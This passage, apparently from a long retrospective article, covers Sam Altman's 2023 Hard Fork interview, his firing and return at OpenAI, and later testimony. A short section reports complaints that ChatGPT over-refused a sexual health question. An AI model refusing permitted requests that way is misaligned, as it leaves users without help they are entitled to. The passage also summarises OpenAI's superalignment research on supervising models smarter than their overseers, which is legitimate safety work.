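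Altman thought OpenAI could align GPT-4 "reasonably well", which left the social problem of deciding what the rules should be. OpenAI had given grants to research teams to design democratic ways of doing this. Altman's idea was for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to spend a few hours a year answering questions about the model's default behaviour and its outer limits. The chatbot could explain how an answer would affect other people and ask whether the user wanted to keep it, and a later model would learn from the combined answers. He said people who never use ChatGPT would eventually need a say too.

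OpenAI has tried this only on a small scale. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked about a thousand people how its models should behave and had changed some of its written rules in response. Even a perfect full-scale poll would address only half of the problem, because a system cleverer than its developers might still not do what people want.

That second half was the superalignment team's job. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Altman told the hosts that the team's first result would be out soon, and it was published in December. The researchers had used a small model to supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. On language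 tasks, GPT-4 then performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was much better than the model supervising it but below what GPT-4 was capable of.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman had made no forecast about the team, but OpenAI had promised it computing power, and Fortune reported that month that the company never delivered it.

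He preferred to let individual users decide other matters. The hosts complained that ChatGPT reacted to a question about sexual health as if it were about to call the police. Altman said nobody wants a computer to scold them, defended starting out "super conservative", and promised that adults would be able to relax the limits. He had misgivings about AI girlfriends and boyfriends, but did not think he should impose his view of what was good on other people.

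### Regulation and extinction

Two weeks before the interview, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that number of operations. The hosts relayed an objection from a senior executive at a large technology company, who said that these models enabled no harm that the internet did not already enable, and that the order let wealthy firms keep newcomers from catching up.

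Altman disagreed on almost every point. He said that no small company trained models that large, that at the time no big one did either, and that reporting was not much of a burden. He thought the comparison with the internet showed "either dishonesty or lack of understanding", because GPT-4 could already do some new things and its successors would do more. He wanted proactive rules for the most powerful systems and as few rules as possible for small companies and open-source projects. He found this message so hard to get across that he had "sort of become a villain".

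Altman wanted the threshold to be based on what a model can do in tests rather than on the computing power used to train it. That would be a better measure of danger, since engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing power. But the cruder measure is still useful for giving the government early notice, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before the run starts, and it can't test the model until the model exists.

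President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Altman's emphasis also changed. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee that the government license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He could still favour reporting, which was all Biden's order had asked for, but that is much less than the licensing he had suggested.

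The hosts also raised the charge that Altman was lying about extinction to bring about rules that would hurt smaller competitors. They named Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, as someone who had recently said something similar. Altman answered, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He thought the future was going to be great, and that people usually have to deal with the risks of a dangerous technology before they can enjoy it. He also pointed out that Ng had once compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Less than six months earlier, Altman had signed the extinction statement. His answer is consistent with signing it if he thought extinction was unlikely but well worth preventing, though he never said how unlikely.

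### Copyright and advertising

The hosts asked Altman what he would say to writers and artists who thought it unethical to train models on their work without permission. He first said that OpenAI's image generator blocked requests for such artists' work. When the hosts said they meant the use of the work for training, he argued that "AI should be allowed to read the internet and learn", as people do, though it "shouldn't be regurgitating" what it had read. He argued that someone who learns physics from a textbook does not owe the author something for every later calculation. He also hoped to find ways to share revenue with artists who wanted to be included.

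The comparison with a student is reasonable but limited, because a student has normally bought or borrowed the textbook and does not go on to answer physics questions for a hundred million people who might otherwise have bought a copy.

Six weeks later, in December 2023, the hosts' employer, The New York Times, made much the same argument in court when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The complaint included long passages from Times articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. The suit soon made things awkward on the show. When Altman came on stage at Hard Fork's first live taping, in June 2025, he brought up the suit before the hosts could ask him anything.

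The copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft is still undecided. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, a dozen similar cases have been before one Manhattan judge, Sidney Stein, since April 2025, and the parties have asked him to rule without a trial. The main issue is whether training is fair use, which in American law permits some copying without permission. OpenAI and Microsoft still say that the models "learn" from the works. The publishers say that this is unlicensed copying and that the resulting products compete with their own. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they also deny that putting articles online gave anyone an implied licence to use them. The Justice Department has taken the companies' side, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft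 Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In late November 2026, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced that the written arguments in the authors' case were complete and that a hearing was still to be scheduled.

OpenAI has since given a figure for the regurgitation Altman mentioned. It told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from one side's expert and depends on how long a passage must be to count as verbatim. It also mostly concerns the model's output, while the hosts and the publishers had both asked about what went into it.

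Advertising is a simpler case of a changed policy. Altman complained to the hosts about reading a story on his phone with one line of text visible between the ads. ChatGPT had no ads, and he said this was intentional because "ads plus AI can get a little dystopic". He wanted to offer everyone good AI for free without ads, but added, "We're not saying never."

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads in the United States, below the answers, for adults on the free version and the $8-a-month plan. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called this "a major shift". By the end of August, ads were earning $1 billion a year at the current rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT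 Ads to 26 More Countries* later reported more than 100,000 advertisers. In December, OpenAI's finance chief gave an annual rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), but that was just after the Cyber Monday sales. The rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. If it keeps those promises, it avoids the worst of what Ezra Klein warned about on the show in April 2023. But it matches ads to the conversation, so it now earns more when people talk to ChatGPT about things they might buy. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if this incentive slowly began to affect the answers.

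### "All gas, no brakes"

Near the end, the hosts asked Altman about rumours about him, including one that he had a secret Twitter account on which he was much less careful. He said he used to have one, but had become too well known and could not keep up the security it required.

The hosts had also heard a second, related theory that Altman was secretly an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible. According to this theory, his diplomacy and calls for regulation were a front, and he really wanted "all gas, no brakes".

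Altman said no, certainly not, and that he doubted most people who used the slogan meant it either. He added, "But I do think we should go to the future." He thought this probably set him apart from most AI companies. He believed AI was good and wanted to see it built, and he said, "I don't secretly hate what I do all day." He named nobody, but four months earlier Roose had published a profile of Anthropic that described many employees who dreaded what they were making.

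Altman then said his optimism might make him an accelerationist compared with most people who work on AI, but of the people who call themselves accelerationists he said, "I'm clearly not them." He placed himself somewhere in between, where he thought people would want OpenAI's chief executive to be, and described his position as gas and brakes. He said AI would be the most important and beneficial technology humanity had yet invented, but could be "quite disastrous" if people weren't careful.

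Altman's answer was candid, but he didn't say what would make him slow down. Earlier in the interview, the hosts had asked what he would never let OpenAI's models be used for. He ruled out anything illegal or dangerous and said the rest depended on how the technology developed. The board removed him two days later, and the hosts returned to the recording.

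## How did the emergency episodes explain the firing, and what did they get right?

The directors who fired Altman ran the charity that controlled OpenAI. Their job was to protect its mission, even at the investors' expense.

Newton explained how OpenAI got this structure in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, his Platformer column of Monday 20 November 2023. In 2015 the founders considered a government project but saw no practical way to start one. They also considered an ordinary startup, but did not want a single for-profit company to control something as powerful as superintelligence. They settled on a nonprofit and set out to raise $1 billion. Four years later they had learned that even $1 billion would not pay for training large models, so they created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. It could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could get back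 at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. According to a New Yorker passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, the directors had a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. McCauley and Toner had both worked in the effective altruism movement. Firing Altman took four votes, which in practice meant everyone except him and Brockman.

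The board had the power to fire the chief executive but no way to make anyone else stay. Many employees were about to sell their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the company trained its models on Microsoft's computers.

### Friday: "something just isn't adding up"

Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. According to China Entrepreneur magazine (2026), which retells Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, and responded by asking how he could help. OpenAI then announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

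Hard Fork recorded its first emergency episode that night, when the hosts knew little beyond the text of the announcement. Newton said he had sent something like 40,000 text messages and still had no answer. Even people very close to the company did not know the reason for the firing, and Microsoft had reportedly received a minute's notice.

Newton made one good inference. He said that colleagues do not usually follow a chief executive who leaves over a personal scandal, so Brockman's resignation suggested that the dispute was about OpenAI itself. He then guessed that it might concern Altman's other ventures. Altman was reportedly raising a new venture fund, and he had co-founded Worldcoin, which scans people's eyeballs and gives them cryptocurrency. Newton had seen other chief executives lose their jobs over "financial entanglements" that they had failed to disclose properly. He said he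 had no reporting to support this explanation, but he kept coming back to it.

Roose had heard another theory, that directors with ties to effective altruism had moved against Altman over AI safety. He warned that it was "very vague and not confirmed", and he doubted it because Altman had created enormous value and had picked most of the board himself. Boards also tend to let a departing leader pretend he wants more time with his family, but this one had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour. Roose could not see how a disagreement about safety was enough to explain that.

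Both hosts judged the board much as they would judge any other company's. Altman's success in creating value would be a strong argument against firing him if the directors' job were to create value, but that wasn't their job. Newton described the structure, called it "just weird" and said it made a shock like this more likely, but he didn't explain its purpose.

### Monday: safety after all?

Over the weekend Altman tried to negotiate his return, failed, and accepted an offer to run a new research group at Microsoft with Brockman. The board hired Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, as the next interim chief executive. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned. According to China Entrepreneur's account of Hao's book, Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever signed too, and apologised for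 his part in the firing.

By then there were several conflicting official explanations. Sutskever had told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits humanity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with finance, business, safety or security. Shear denied that the board had acted over "any specific disagreement on safety" but did not give the reason.

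In Monday's episode, Roose reported that safety was at least part of the reason for the firing after all. Newton said he regretted not having explained the board's mission on Friday. Both criticised how the directors had handled the firing. They also looked for clues in their interview with Altman, who had told them he was not secretly an accelerationist. But the board had accused Altman of misleading its members in private, and nothing he said to two journalists could show whether he had.

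In his column the same day, Newton asked whether the board "had a point", and he thought it did. OpenAI had reportedly launched ChatGPT partly because it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Two weeks before the firing, OpenAI announced customisable chatbots that were a step towards autonomous agents, which reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Altman was also looking for billions of dollars to start a company that would make AI chips. That could speed up AI everywhere, which was in tension with his role as head of a charity meant to develop it cautiously. Newton pointed out that the directors' job was explicitly to ignore the money.

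Newton was just as clear that the directors had failed. He wrote in Platformer that their silence had made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story", and that they had nearly destroyed the institution they were supposed to look after. He also thought they could not have won even with a good explanation, because most employees no longer gave the nonprofit much thought.

That last claim now looks too strong. The New Yorker writers Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in April 2026 and discussed it on *Hard Fork*, in an episode transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026). Farrow said that several prominent investors who had given Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023, and whose support helped bring him back, were no longer sure they would have done so if they had known everything. This is easy to say two and a half years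 later, but it suggests that the board lost potential allies by staying silent.

### Wednesday: the paper and the verdict

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

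The third emergency episode, on 22 November, discussed a new Times report that Altman and Toner had clashed some weeks earlier over a research paper she had co-written. The paper was about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. It contrasted Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot to avoid adding to the hype, with OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors. Altman complained to her that criticism from a director carries a lot of weight, and that it was damaging while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

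Roose concluded that "the capitalists have won". Newton was less sweeping and had ended his column on Monday by saying that the directors "were right to worry about the terms on which we build the future".

### What came out later

Much more evidence has appeared since, mostly from people who took part.

| Explanation | In the episodes | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed business interests | Newton's leading guess on Friday | Directors were surprised to learn that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, but this was one complaint among several |
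| A dispute over AI safety | Roose doubted it on Friday and called it part of the story on Monday | No decisive dispute has emerged, but directors said Altman misinformed them about safety reviews |
| A move by effective altruists | A rumour Roose passed on with a warning | Sutskever began the discussions, and much of his evidence came from Murati |
| Toner's paper | Wednesday's new detail | It led to an attempt to remove her, which added to the distrust |
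| Lack of candour | The board's own statement, read out on Friday | The reason that every director who has spoken at length gives |

Toner gave her first detailed account on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. One of her examples was the release of ChatGPT, which she raised again in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage, she testified that she had learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

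Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave more specific examples in her 2025 book on Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, lists several. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. Roose had reported in 2024 that the test involved a new version of Bing, which drew complaints that it behaved strangely towards users. So OpenAI's directors had reason to worry about how Altman kept them informed even before Roose's conversation with Sydney.

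The same excerpt supports Newton's Friday guess that disclosure could be a problem, although he had the wrong investments in mind. He was thinking of Worldcoin and the new venture fund, but the directors were surprised to learn that Altman himself owned OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, and he gave up ownership in 2024.

The dispute over Toner's paper also turned out to be about candour. In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said that. Directors who compare notes and find a false report like this will start to doubt other things they have heard second-hand.

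Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". In a further part of the report, carried by 97.9 WEVE, he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Murati made a similar complaint in recorded testimony, describing Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

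McCauley's testimony makes the strongest connection between this and safety. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said she had joined the board cautiously optimistic about a structure that could resist investor pressure but depended on management keeping the directors informed. By 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. A board can agree with every safety decision a chief executive makes and still conclude that it can't oversee him, because it doesn't know whether the reviews he describes took place. Shear's denial and Roose's report on Monday can therefore both be true.

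It also helps explain the board's silence, which baffled the hosts. Marantz told them there was no "smoking gun", only a long accumulation of incidents, and joked that the case against Altman should have been a 16,000-word article instead of a secret list. Hagey adds that, more practically, the directors did not want to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, whom they were counting on to calm the staff. Instead, she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit.

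### Altman's side

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider. Asked about his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, he said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. In April 2026, days after the New Yorker article, he wrote a blog post in which, according to AI Directory's summary, he admitted mistakes in the board dispute, including a tendency to avoid conflict.

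Altman also has a fair complaint about the process, because the directors never put their accusations to him before they voted. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever conceded that most of the screenshots in his document had come from Murati, that he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved, and that the board was inexperienced and had rushed. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the firing "amateur city" at the trial and said he "never got clarity" on what the lack of candour was.

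The witnesses against Altman also have interests. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies, and the former directors naturally want to justify a decision that went badly. But Arise News reported that Sutskever still holds a stake in OpenAI worth around $7 billion, so he also has a financial interest in its success. The accusations are hard to dismiss because people with such different interests describe the same behaviour, and some of them wrote it down before there was a scandal.

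The departing directors insisted on an outside review, which might have settled more of this. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. The law firm WilmerHale had found a "breakdown in trust", but said the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published about 800 words on the subject. People asked to see the full report for two years before Farrow and Marantz established that none existed. The firm had given its findings orally, and one of the two new directors who oversaw the review told them that a written report had not been needed. The review is weak evidence for either side because nobody outside can check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions.

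The hosts did not entirely agree about the New Yorker investigation either. One said that everyone who looks into Altman comes back with the same story. The other objected that Altman has many thoughtful admirers, who tend to defend him in private. *Hard Fork* also had conflicts to disclose by then, since the Times was suing OpenAI and Newton's fiancé worked at Anthropic. Roose had his own reasons to keep following the subject, including *The AGI Chronicles*, his history of the race to build superintelligence, which prompted CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that October.

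### Did the capitalists win?

Roose's verdict was right about that week. The board used the power OpenAI's founders gave it, and within five days employees and investors forced it to back down. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his terms for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describes Microsoft as instrumental in bringing him back and choosing the new directors.

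Later events also mostly support him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced. OpenAI dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, later in 2024.

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a conventional for-profit company that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after objections from former employees and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns and turned the business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called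 the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent.

The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. One of its committees can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, a condition that the attorneys general secured. The charity is still formally in charge, which is more than "the capitalists have won" suggests. But when the restructuring closed, almost the same people sat on both boards, including Altman, so the Foundation can check the company only if those people are willing to overrule themselves.

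The Foundation has also become very rich. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in May 2026 that the Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School testifying for Musk, whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that a board doing its job could have got more. In 2015 the founders had wanted a board that could say no to investors. Neither man really addressed that concern, though a $200 billion shareholding gives the Foundation its own reason to want the share price to rise.

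Another board might find it easier to replace Altman, for reasons that have little to do with the charity. Marantz told the hosts that it was now possible to imagine OpenAI without him, since a company that large can replace its leader as Apple replaced Steve Jobs with Tim Cook. He and Farrow had heard that senior executives were again discussing a successor, which OpenAI denied.
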